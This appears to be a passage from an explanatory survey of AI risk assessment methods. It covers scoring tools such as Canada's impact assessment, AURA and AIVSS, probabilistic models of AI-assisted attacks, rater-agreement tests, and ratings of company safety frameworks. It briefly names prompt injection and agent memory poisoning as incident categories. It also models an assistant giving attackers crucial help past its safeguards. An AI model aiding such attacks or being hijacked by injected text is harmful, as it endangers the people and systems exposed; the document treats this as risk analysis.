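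The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording of the questions. One question asks whether the system makes the decision itself or only supports an officer, which is the difference between A and B. Even if this question were worth ten points, it would change the percentage by only six percentage points. Another asks what proportion of clients the system covers, but not how many. A programme that uses its system for all of its 500 clients therefore picks the top answer, while one that uses it for half of its 20 million clients picks the second lowest.

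### A deduction with a cliff

A department that earns at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points can deduct 15% from its risk score. Below that threshold, it gets no deduction. For example, a system with 135 risk points, or 80% of the maximum, is at Level IV. Earning 62 mitigation points lowers its score to 68%, which is Level III, but with 61 it stays at Level IV.

The deduction doesn't depend on any particular safeguard. Consultation accounts for 10 of the 77 points, so a department that did everything except consult anyone would have 67, comfortably enough for the deduction. Separate rules require the department to consult its lawyers, but the score doesn't reflect whether it did.

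The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But it can understate risk, because a department that doesn't know whether a decision is reversible gets a lower risk score than one that knows it isn't. OWASP's defaults handle this better by assuming the worse case until someone shows otherwise.

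Canada's process has an advantage over most private ones because departments must publish the results. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps prioritise active claims lists a risk score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The mitigation score is too low to earn a deduction from the risk score, but the system is still Level I, so it needs no peer review or public notice. Someone who disagrees can read the department's answers and dispute them one by one.

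### A weighted sum that measures its own spread

Weights could protect the important attributes if someone chooses them for that purpose. *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) scores each action of an agent from 0 to 1 on several dimensions of risk, takes a weighted average and multiplies it by 100. In its sample scheme, the agent may go ahead on its own if the score is below 30, and must ask a human if it is 60 or more. In between, it applies safeguards that depend on where the risk lies. Satta Chiris and Mishra wanted a formula that is quick to compute and easy to explain because the agent can run the assessment itself while it works, with a language model supplying the scores.

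They suggest giving 50% of the weight to universal dimensions such as accountability, transparency, fairness and privacy, 40% to the rules of the particular field and 10% to dangers specific to the action. They chose the universal dimensions by looking for overlap between eleven governance frameworks, all of which included accountability. This method finds the dimensions that the frameworks agree on, but failures in those dimensions may not be the most harmful.

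Suppose B is about to order a dose that could kill the patient. The assessor scores the danger specific to this action at 1 and everything else at 0.2. The total out of 100 is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 100 = 28, so B is allowed to place the order.

Satta Chiris and Mishra recognise that averages can hide such a peak, so they add a measure of how unevenly the risk is spread across the dimensions. This measure is 200 times the weighted standard deviation of the dimension scores and runs from 0 to 100. The lethal order has a spread of 48. An action with 0.28 on every dimension would have the same overall score of 28 but a spread of 0. They recommend a targeted review when the overall score is low and the spread is high. This improves on a bare sum only if the software acts on the spread, and the sample thresholds use only the overall score.

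The warning also weakens as the weight gets smaller. If the specific danger carried 1% of the weight instead of 10%, the spread would be only 16, even though the dose would be just as lethal.

### Three agents under three rules

The rules fail in different places, so a designer has to choose which failure is easiest to live with. Take three invented agents with ten ratings each, and suppose that each contains a flaw with a base score of 9.0:

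| Ratings | Average | Highest | AIVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 1 and nine 0s | 0.1 | 1 | 9.1 |
| Ten 0.5s | 0.5 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Ten 1s | 1.0 | 1 | 10.0 |

An average puts the agent with one severe property far below the other two. That may be right if the property is a trade secret in the algorithm, but it may be badly wrong if the property is direct control of a drug pump. Taking the highest rating avoids that error but gives the agent the same score as one that is severe in every respect. AIVSS ranks the agents in the same order as the average but rates all three critical, so a reader who follows the advice to look only at the band won't see the order.

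Which of these matters depends on the decision. When a committee decides whether an agent needs an independent review, missing a dangerous agent is usually worse than reviewing a harmless one, which favours using the highest rating as the score. This works best when there are only a handful of attributes and few agents get top ratings. It produces too many ties to decide which agent to fix first, as the car industry's priority table does. A sum at least gives an order, although ARC's sums would put a tool-using agent ahead of a self-driving car.

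### A table in place of a formula

OWASP is also working on decision trees, which lead from a few questions to a priority without any arithmetic. It presents them as a complement to the scores. CERT/CC's *AIVSS*, an unfinished draft by a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software flaws, has three questions with three answers each. The first is whether attackers already exploit the flaw. The others are how much freedom the agent has and how much damage it could do to the systems and people it can affect. The 27 combinations lead to four priorities, from "defer" to "immediate". These are the nine for the worst damage, which includes physical harm and threats to public safety:

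| Exploitation | "Copilot" under human oversight | "Specialist" with autonomy in one domain | "Prime mover" with broad autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None known | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Public demonstration | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Active attacks | Immediate | Immediate | Immediate |

"Out-of-cycle" means sooner than the normal schedule. A is a copilot and B is a specialist, so they get the same priority in every row, and the clinician makes no difference.

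The draft is no better than AIVSS on this point, but its fault is much easier to find and fix. The two identical columns are plainly visible, and the designers could change B's priority by editing one cell. In AIVSS, increasing the effect of autonomy would change the score of every autonomous agent. However, a table has to be small. Covering AIVSS's ten factors with three levels each would take 59,049 cells, even without including the flaw itself.

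Like the top severity category in Khlaaf's table, the worst damage category here covers both a flaw that could injure one patient and one that could lead to D.

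## Modelling scenarios with probabilities instead of scores

An assessor can avoid such broad categories by listing the events that lead to the harm, estimating how likely each one is given the ones before, and multiplying the estimates. The result is a number of accidents or victims per year, which distinguishes a flaw that could injure one patient from one that could lead to D.

Context, autonomy and population then don't need their own ratings, because each changes particular steps. Removing the clinician from A deletes the step that stops nine out of ten harmful orders. Moving the system to a children's ward might change how often the model gets a dose wrong. With ten times as many patients, the same chain of events starts ten times as often.

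### Trees and networks

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to the 1975 American reactor safety study, the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

An event tree starts from one event and branches forwards. In the hospital, the model writes a dangerous order, the automatic checks stop it or miss it, and then the clinician stops it or misses it. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the probability of the outcome at its end.

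A fault tree starts from the harm and works backwards through "and" and "or" gates. A patient in A gets an overdose if the model writes a dangerous order and the checks miss it and the clinician misses it. The checks might miss it because the drug has no maximum dose on file or because the software is down.

A Bayesian network represents each uncertain quantity as a node, with arrows from causes to effects. Each node has a table of probabilities for every combination of its causes. This helps when one cause affects several steps, such as when a night shift makes both the clinician and the pharmacist less careful. New evidence about one node also changes the probabilities of the others. However, the tables grow quickly. A yes-or-no node with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so they can't easily represent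 attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

### Three uncertain steps to D

So far D's probability of 1 in 100,000 has been a single judgement. Suppose that experts divide it into three steps:

| Step | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts to cause a mass disaster with the assistant's help | 1 a year | 0.1 to 10 a year |
| Chance that an attempt gets crucial help past the safeguards | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 |
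| Chance that it then succeeds and harms a million people | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 |

The medians multiply to 1 in 100,000. Each range extends ten times either way, but the range of the product doesn't extend a thousand times either way, because all three estimates are unlikely to be far too low at once. If the uncertainty about each step is lognormal (its logarithm follows a bell curve) and the errors are independent, the product's 90% range is

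$$10^{\sqrt{3}} \approx 54$$

times either way. D could happen as often as once in 1,850 years or as rarely as once in 5.4 million.

The mean is much higher than the median. On a logarithmic scale, each step has a standard deviation of ln 10 ÷ 1.645, or about 1.40, so the variance of the product is 3 × 1.40², or about 5.9. The mean of a lognormal distribution is $e^{\sigma^2/2}$ times its median, or about 19 times here. D's expected harm is therefore near 190 people a year, compared with a median of ten. If the true frequency is 54 times the median, the expected harm is 530 people a year higher than the median suggests, but if it is 54 times lower, the expected harm is less than ten people a year lower.

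Someone deciding about D this year should use the mean, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 5,300. So D matches A only if we treat 1 in 100,000 as exact.

More than three quarters of the expected harm of 190 comes from the highest 5% of possible frequencies, the part of the distribution that experts know least about. If the experts are overconfident and their ranges contain the truth only 80% of the time instead of 90%, the expected harm rises to about 1,100. If each range extended a factor of three either way instead of ten, the expected harm would be about 20. The lognormal shape is also an assumption. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026), which estimates losses from software flaws, uses it for the cost of cyber incidents but warns that it understates the extreme tail.

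### When the errors go together

The steps can depend on each other in two ways. An attack is more likely to succeed if the attacker got good help, and the third step already allows for this because it assumes that the second has happened. But the experts' errors can also be correlated. Someone who overrates what AI can do will probably give too high an estimate for both the second and third steps. The effect on D is large:

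| Correlation between each pair of errors | 90% range, either way | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54 times | 190 |
| 0.5 | 280 times | 3,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 times | 28,000 |

(These figures cap each probability at 1, which a lognormal distribution doesn't do by itself.)

Errors can also offset each other. An expert who counts amateurs as serious attackers will estimate more attempts and, if consistent, a lower chance of success. With a correlation of −0.25 between each pair of errors, the range shrinks to a factor of 17 either way and the expected harm falls to about 43.

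Jackson and colleagues report that most current models of AI risk assume that their parameters are independent, an assumption they consider rarely justified. Checking it gets harder as a model grows, because five parameters form ten pairs and ten parameters form 45.

Evidence about one step can reduce the uncertainty a lot. Suppose 100 testers, each as capable as a serious attacker, try to get the crucial help from the assistant and all fail. High values for the second step then become much less plausible, and its mean falls from 2.6% to about 0.5%. If the errors are independent, D's expected harm drops from 190 to about 40. On the five-by-five matrix, D would get the same score before and after the test. However, the calculation assumes that the testers are as capable as a real attacker, who may also have more time.

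### Probabilities that end in a matrix

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) apply the engineering tradition to general-purpose AI in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They choose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. The assessor works through a list of what the system can do, what it knows, what it can reach and which parts of society it could affect. For each item, the assessor considers what harm would become possible if that property alone were as strong as it could plausibly be.

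The assessor looks for harm from both failure and competence. B can hurt a patient by getting a dose wrong, while the public assistant can hurt someone by correctly answering a poisoner's question. Most accuracy tests would catch only harm from failure.

Next, the assessor traces chains of events forwards from the system's properties and backwards from the harm, and estimates how likely each step is. A simple chain might multiply the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it does, and the probability that the misuse causes harm. Wisakanto and colleagues use nine bands of likelihood, from odds of better than 1 in 10 to less than 1 in a trillion, and six levels of severity, so the assessor doesn't need to give exact figures.

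A table then converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. The analysis therefore ends in a risk matrix, though a much longer one than the five-by-five grid. The summary reports only the highest level among the scenarios, so it gives the same level for ten scenarios at level 6 as for one. A separate tally shows how many scenarios fall in each cell.

If assessors still disagree after comparing their reasons, the framework uses the highest estimate. This protects against underestimating a risk, but it also gives larger teams higher results. If each member's estimate had an independent error of the size assumed for D's steps, the highest of five would typically be about five times the median.

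The evidence for the framework consists of reviews by experts, who praised how it breaks down complicated scenarios. The first user tests used an early spreadsheet version of the tool, and Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of events that have never happened are difficult to validate.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, keep the distributions until the end. In work led by SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, they modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The yearly loss from each is

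$$\text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{damage per success}.$$

They divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and assumed that an attack succeeds only if every step does. Small improvements at each step therefore compound. If each step of a ten-step attack succeeds 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 11% of the time, but at 90% per step it succeeds 35% of the time.

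For each scenario, they first estimated the losses without AI, using case studies and data published by police, government agencies and security companies. Then they asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve particular tasks from two tests of hacking skill, Cybench (40 puzzles from hacking competitions) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws).

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They assessed only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Even that required each expert to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, in each of two rounds. For the other eight scenarios, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts.

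A Monte Carlo simulation then combined the estimates by drawing a random value for every factor, calculating the loss and repeating this many times. Each run used a single expert's estimates. This preserves some of the correlation between errors, because an expert who is pessimistic about everything stays pessimistic throughout the run.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected loss was higher with the best AI systems of October 2025 than without AI. The increase was largest for amateur phishing. An AI system that could solve all the benchmark tasks raised the losses further. No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios.

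In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the expected loss. The simulated experts argued that AI tools can mislead and hinder skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the mean even if the typical value stays the same. The same effect cuts D's expected harm from 190 to 20 when its ranges shrink. Part of the apparent benefit therefore came from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty.

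In the ransomware scenario, real and simulated experts gave probabilities that differed by 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The increase in total risk based on the human experts' estimates could be more than ten times as large as the increase based on the simulated ones. The human estimates had problems too, as one expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure for attacks with AI that was a third of it.

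Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers but think the results can help set priorities. Using the results this way still requires care, since a change in the width of the ranges may have reversed the direction of the effect in two scenarios. Building a model can be useful even before anyone trusts its output. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out that the work can reveal a bottleneck, a step at which most attacks without AI fail, so evaluators know which ability to test.

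Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose using Bayesian networks for risk thresholds. They want developers to define thresholds as probabilities of harm, so that crossing one triggers a response such as a pause in deployment. They work through the variables for AI-assisted phishing but don't propose a specific threshold. They favour Bayesian networks over Monte Carlo simulation because simulation typically needs historical data. However, the two methods can be combined without relying mainly on such data. For the cyber models, Murray and colleagues ran a simulation on a Bayesian network filled largely with expert estimates.

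### The case against numbers

The old objection to the reactor safety study, that nobody can list every scenario, applies here too. Murray and colleagues concede that their method can't handle entirely new kinds of attack. It also works poorly when a known kind of attacker takes on a new target. If amateurs have never attacked a uranium plant, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it by any factor still gives zero. Scoring methods have the same limitation, because a hazard that isn't on the list gets no score. But readers may be more likely to mistake "1 in 5,300 a year" for a complete account of the risk than they would a score of 10 out of 64.

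The data are poor even for familiar attacks. Victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, and criminals rarely report failed attempts, so it is hard to know how often a given step succeeds. The comparison with a world without AI is also becoming harder. According to the workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues, it may soon be difficult to find attacks that made no use of AI, and then only experiments with recruited participants could measure what AI adds. D's second step is also difficult to estimate because it depends on safeguards, and Ziosi and colleagues note that many controls for advanced AI have no long record of use.

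Attackers adapt to defences, and Touzet and colleagues warn that this quickly makes models based on past attacks obsolete. Murray and colleagues left out improvements that defenders might make in response to AI because they thought attackers would probably adopt AI faster. Their estimates could be too high if defenders catch up.

An attacker whom the assistant refuses to help can also try another model. Suppose that the disaster in D would have a probability of 1 in 150,000 a year even if the assistant didn't exist. The assistant then adds 1 in 300,000, so even perfect safeguards would prevent only a third of the expected harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) subtracts in this way for cyberattacks, summing the difference between harm with and without AI over all the routes it considers.

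The subtraction can also be misused. Jackson and colleagues object in their paper on thresholds that most developers compare a new model with existing AI instead of with a world without AI. If each model raised the risk by 20% over the previous one, ten releases would raise it about sixfold, although no comparison would show an increase of more than 20%.

Finally, Ziosi and colleagues warn that quantitative scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, especially when people use them to compare different kinds of risk or to allocate money. This is a fair objection to publishing only "190 people a year" for D. It is a weaker objection to publishing the whole distribution, although people who quote it may still leave out the range.

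### When the error bars are too wide

In June 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), which presents the conclusions of a meeting of experts. The paper recommends estimating the likelihood and severity of harm wherever possible, then sorting AI systems into tiers with safeguards chosen in advance. If the error bars are too wide, assessors should define the tiers by scenarios instead, with the complete scenario as the top tier and partial versions as lower ones. For D, a lower tier might be a failed attack in which the assistant gave real help. Where scenarios don't work either, assessors should fall back on tests of what the model can do.

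Caputo and colleagues consider cybersecurity well suited to numerical estimates because it has a record of past attacks and a system for reporting new ones. They also expect minor harm to appear before major harm, since attackers will exploit weak systems before well-defended ones. D has no such record, and the first real case could have a million victims.

They also recommend a safety buffer, so that measurement error doesn't put a dangerous system in too low a tier. The buffer should be larger for less certain measurements and for higher tiers. For D, a developer could compare the limit with the top of the 90% range, 1 in 1,850, instead of with the median.

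The memo doesn't specify how wide a range is too wide. The top of D's range is about 2,900 times the bottom, a spread many people would find unacceptable. But a developer who switches to scenario tiers still has to decide whether to release the assistant. Releasing it implies a judgement that the disaster is unlikely enough, and nobody can check that judgement without a written probability.

The fallback makes more sense when the harm itself is hard to measure. Caputo and colleagues give damage to fundamental rights and to the information environment as examples. An assessor could count the people an unfair system rejected, but that count wouldn't measure how bad the discrimination was.

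Ziosi and colleagues leave open how to present a risk that consists of many interacting scenarios, and whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole system unacceptable. The second question remains open even with a probability distribution for each scenario, because it isn't clear that a low risk of cyberattack can make up for a high risk of D.

### A rough distribution or a careful score

For D, even a rough distribution is more informative than a careful score. NVIDIA's score of 10 for D ignores the number of victims. The three-step model, with independent errors, puts D's expected harm between about 0.2 and 540 people a year. That range is wide, but the model gives D an even chance of being worse than A and about a one in six chance of being more than ten times worse. Those odds make it hard to justify ignoring D.

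The model also helps to compare safeguards. If a better filter made attackers ten times less likely to get crucial help, the expected harm from this route would fall about tenfold, even if the estimates for the other two steps were badly wrong. The developer would still have to check whether attackers would switch to another AI model.

For other risks the extra work isn't worthwhile. Murray and colleagues' experts needed weeks or months for one scenario, which is far too long to spend on a tool that sorts old letters. For A, the hospital can count the victims and test its clinicians, and would learn more from that than from asking experts to guess.

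A careless distribution can also be worse than a careful score. If the experts chose "ten times either way" only because it is a round number, the expected harm of 190 has little basis, since nearly all the difference between 10 and 190 comes from those ranges. The developer should therefore publish the range for each step and the reasons for it. A reader with good evidence that the number of attempts is known to within three times either way could then recalculate the expected harm as about 90.

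## Testing whether an assessment can be trusted

Recalculating D's expected harm with a narrower range is a small test of an assessment. It changes one input that could reasonably have been different and checks whether the conclusion holds. Scoring methods should face tests of the same kind:

| Test | Procedure | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Rater agreement | Several people rate the same systems separately, and again months later | The rating depends on who did it, or when |
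| Weights and scales | Recalculate with other defensible weights and scale values | A different system comes first |
| Splitting and copying | Divide one hazard into several, or list one attribute twice | Priorities change although the risk hasn't |
| Extra option | Add a system that has no bearing on the others | The others change order |
| Spread | Count the systems in each tier | Nearly all of them share one tier |
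| Prediction | Fix the scores, then record incidents | High scorers cause no more harm than low scorers |

### Do raters agree?

The share of identical ratings can mislead. If two assessors each put 95% of systems in the top tier at random, they agree 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected from chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

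The two assessors have a kappa of 0, where 1 is perfect agreement. Krippendorff's alpha works similarly for larger groups. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also reports raw agreement, because both statistics can be low or unstable when one answer dominates, even if raters usually agree.

*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) tested version 3.1 of CVSS, the predecessor of the version AIVSS builds on. The study asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to rate four security flaws each. For a flaw in Google Chrome, about 70% answered that an attacker would come through the network, and 30% that the attack was local. Raters split about 60:40 on whether the damage could spread beyond the flawed component, for all five flaws examined. With that split, two random raters agree 52% of the time.

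Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same flaws again. 68% of them changed at least one severity rating, and 51 of the 118 repeated ratings changed. Years of experience with CVSS made no difference, but people who consulted the official documentation while rating did better. Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose questions and flaws that experts found contentious, so everyday ratings are probably more consistent.

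Raters of AI systems agree more when they check whether a text contains something than when they judge harm. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), pairs of volunteers scored reports about AI models and gave the same score in 85% of 390 cases, with an alpha of 0.75 for one set and 0.83 for the other. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) used language models to judge the risk in answers to patients. Alpha was 0.48 for the overall risk score and between 0.53 and 0.71 for categories with telltale wording, such as dosage. It was only 0.19 for high-alert medication, the category a hospital would worry about most in B.

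How closely assessors appear to agree also depends on the statistic used. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored 30 security controls from 0 to 3. Their scores matched exactly for 60% of the controls and were within one level for 97%. Kappa was 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how heavily the formula penalised larger disagreements. A one-level difference decides the outcome if a threshold lies between the two levels.

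In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI answers about mental health. Their ratings for severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.91, so they were mostly giving one overall judgement twice. A risk matrix based on such ratings contains little more information than a single rating. One expert also consistently saw more potential harm than the others. Averaging the ratings would treat that expert's view as noise, although it was coherent and might have been right.

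*Beyond the Mandate* (2026) describes a good way to test AIVSS. Eight people each answer the questions about the flaw and the agent for 15 of 25 threats, and the researchers calculate the severity bands. This separation makes it harder for participants to work backwards from a preferred result, as one of Wunder and colleagues' participants admitted doing by choosing "physical" as the attack route to force a low score. The researchers also decided in advance that, to pass, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for agreement must be at least 0.61.

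If the rater is a language model, repeating the same run tests very little. In *Beyond accuracy* (2026), repeated runs with the same configuration disagreed on only 2.78% of labels, but one fixed threshold flagged from 0.9% to 41.0% of outputs, depending on the configuration. Some of that variation may come from how the researchers extracted the scores. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) is a much broader test, comparing 241 models with five runs at each setting. But models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts.

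### Twelve safety policies under other weights

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies in which twelve AI companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which gave 780 scores between 0% and 100%. The median company got 18% overall. These were the top five:

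| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |

The researchers based the weights on their own view of what matters for managing risk. Each of the four dimensions counts for 25% of the total, and the parts of each dimension are weighted too. For example, finding previously unknown risks counts for 20% of the first dimension, or 5% of the total.

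All twelve policies score low regardless of how the four dimensions are weighted. No company scores above 49% on any dimension, so no weighting can bring a company's overall score to 50%. The median score on each dimension is between 16% and 21%.

The order at the top is much less secure. OpenAI would overtake Anthropic if governance had a weight of less than about 19% and the other dimensions were weighted equally. The appendix gives OpenAI a score of 25% for analysing risks instead of 28%, and that correction alone would lower the threshold to about 14%. Google DeepMind would pass Meta if treating risks had a weight of more than about 34%.

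Stelling and colleagues also calculate that a company matching its best-scoring peer on each criterion would score 51%, nearly three times the median. This figure depends heavily on the weights, because the same calculation gives 28% for analysing risks and 75% for governance.

The choice of scale can also change the ranking. Its levels are 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. A company that scores 0, 0 and 75% on three equally weighted criteria averages 25%, while one that scores 10, 25 and 25% averages 20%. If the seven levels were evenly spaced, the averages would be 22% and 28%, and the second company would rank higher.

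The choice of what to score can change an assessment's results. AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than the written policies, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference from their own ranking to their focus on explicit commitments, which Meta's policy states more firmly. Their ranking alone is therefore not enough to judge how careful a company actually is.

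Publishing the scores for each dimension makes all these checks possible. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) also lets users change how much a model's capability counts towards its total score.

### Copies, additions and crowded tiers

Listing the same attribute twice gives it extra weight. If Stelling and colleagues had listed risk identification twice under different names, making five equally weighted dimensions, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by 33.0% to 32.6%. An assessor can look for accidental duplicates by checking which attributes always rise and fall together. The mental health experts' severity and likelihood ratings would be an obvious pair to check. Splitting one hazard into ten entries by ward, as with A on the risk matrix, tests for the same weakness in the list of risks.

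Adding a thirteenth company wouldn't change the other twelve companies' scores, because the criteria are fixed. But it could raise the 51% ceiling, even if the new company scored poorly on all but one criterion.

An easy measure of spread is the chance that two randomly chosen systems land in different tiers. *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025) sorted 138 language-model-generated uses of AI into the tiers of the EU AI Act, with 10 unacceptable, 66 high risk, and 62 limited or low risk. Two randomly chosen uses would land in different tiers 56% of the time, close to the maximum of 67% for three tiers. Under ARC's rule, this chance would be below 2% if ratings were evenly distributed.

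An even spread of systems across the tiers doesn't show that the tiers are right, since random assignment would also produce one. The spread also depends on the sample, and generated uses may not resemble what companies build. Experts found too little information to choose a tier for 14 of the 138, while the model classified those 14 as low risk.

### From a score to a decision

A threshold is a score that triggers an action, and tiers are a series of thresholds, each with different duties. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) explains how the Forum's members, all large AI developers, use two thresholds in sequence. When a model reaches a capability threshold, the developer adds safeguards and examines the risk more closely. The developer then uses a second threshold to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue training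 or release the model.

Where to put the threshold for a review depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. If a review costs $50,000 and missing a dangerous system costs $5 million, a review that reliably finds the danger is worthwhile whenever the chance that the system is dangerous exceeds 1%. We can't tell whether a system that scores 6 out of 10 is above that 1% unless someone has checked how often systems with that score turn out to be dangerous.

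Uncertainty around the threshold should also affect the decision. Experts in Saeri and colleagues' study estimated a 12.8% chance that false information would cause a catastrophe under business as usual. The confidence interval, 8.9% to 18.1%, includes the study's 10% reference line. The researchers warn that small changes to the definitions of harm could move risks across that line, and they don't present it as a limit on acceptable risk.

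Some limits are meant to apply regardless of the benefits. The EU AI Act's prohibitions are an example, although Gasiola and colleagues note that the Act allows a few exceptions. Such a limit is easiest to enforce if it concerns something people can observe, like a connection to a weapon. An absolute limit of 1 in 100,000 on the chance of a disaster such as D is harder to enforce, because a developer could comply by finding a more optimistic expert.

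### When developers rate themselves

A developer can game a threshold without making a false statement. Suppose a model's true score on a test of dangerous abilities is 75, the threshold is 70, and each run has a random error with a standard deviation of 5. One run has a 16% chance of scoring below the threshold. If the developer does five runs and reports only the lowest score, the chance that the reported score is below the threshold rises to 58%.

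When many developers use the same form, gaming can show up in the distribution of scores. Suppose that 36 projects score within five points of a threshold, 30 just below it and six just above. If both sides were equally likely, six or fewer would land above it only about once in 29,000 times. Some teams may have got below the threshold by making their systems safer, which is its purpose, so a reviewer would need to rate a sample of the projects again before accusing anyone of gaming.

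Developers can also change the thresholds themselves. Google DeepMind's policy once gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of the acceleration in AI research that would cross a threshold. Stelling and colleagues found that the next version referred only to "substantially accelerating" progress. xAI's draft policy had specific capability thresholds, but xAI removed them from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. Such changes might reflect better knowledge, but outsiders can't tell unless the company explains them. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally and published its reasons.

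Some thresholds depend on what competitors do. As of June 2025, OpenAI's policy allowed it to adjust its safeguards if another company released a comparable system with weaker protections. It first had to confirm that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it had to announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a fixed standard could hold back careful developers while others go ahead. Stelling and colleagues worry that each company that lowers its standards also lowers the baseline for the rest. OpenAI's conditions reduce that danger, provided someone outside the company can check whether it has met them.

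Wrong self-ratings can also be honest mistakes. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, had 78 employees of a large company classify AI systems under the EU AI Act with an online tool. In the main phase, 21 of 67 had difficulty with particular questions, most often with whether other product laws required an outside assessment. In the earlier, observed phase, several people misclassified systems because they considered possible misuse when the question was about intended use, although considering misuse would have been better for a risk like D.

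### What an outside reviewer can correct

A reviewer with access to the evidence can find arithmetic errors, generous readings and missing tests. If the developer had to register its tests in advance and hand over every result, it could not report only the best of five runs. But a reviewer who correctly applies a bad rule still gets a bad result. For example, NVIDIA's formula does not include the number of victims, so a reviewer who used it would leave that number out too.

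The scope of a review matters as much as the reviewer's independence. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic promised a third-party review about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a review can confirm that a committee met, but not that its conclusions were right. None of the twelve companies committed to letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

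Stelling and colleagues' own review shows further limits. They read only published policies, so a company with strong private practices but vague documents gets a low score. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it, which improves consistency but doesn't measure whether independent raters would agree. Their organisation, SaferAI, also helped write G42's policy, which came third. They disclose this and publish the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so readers can check whether they were too generous.

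### Comparing scores with incidents

Testing whether an assessment is useful requires comparing its results with actual harm. Ranking AI systems by the length of their names would produce perfect agreement between raters and need no weights, but it would be useless for assessing risk.

Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, checked a list of security risks that they help lead against reported incidents. About 29 practitioners had rated the importance of each risk. Lambros and Wilson used language models to sort 6,639 incidents into the same categories, corrected the counts for sorting errors and compared the resulting ranking with the practitioners' ranking. Weighted kappa was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement could be due to chance.

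The largest disagreements have plausible explanations:

| Risk | Experts' rank | Incident rank | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (malicious instructions in text the model reads) | 1 | 12 | Companies defend against it, so fewer attacks succeed |
| Poisoning an agent's long-term memory | 4 | 16 | The threat is new |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 | Many of the incidents are deepfakes, not flaws in a language model |

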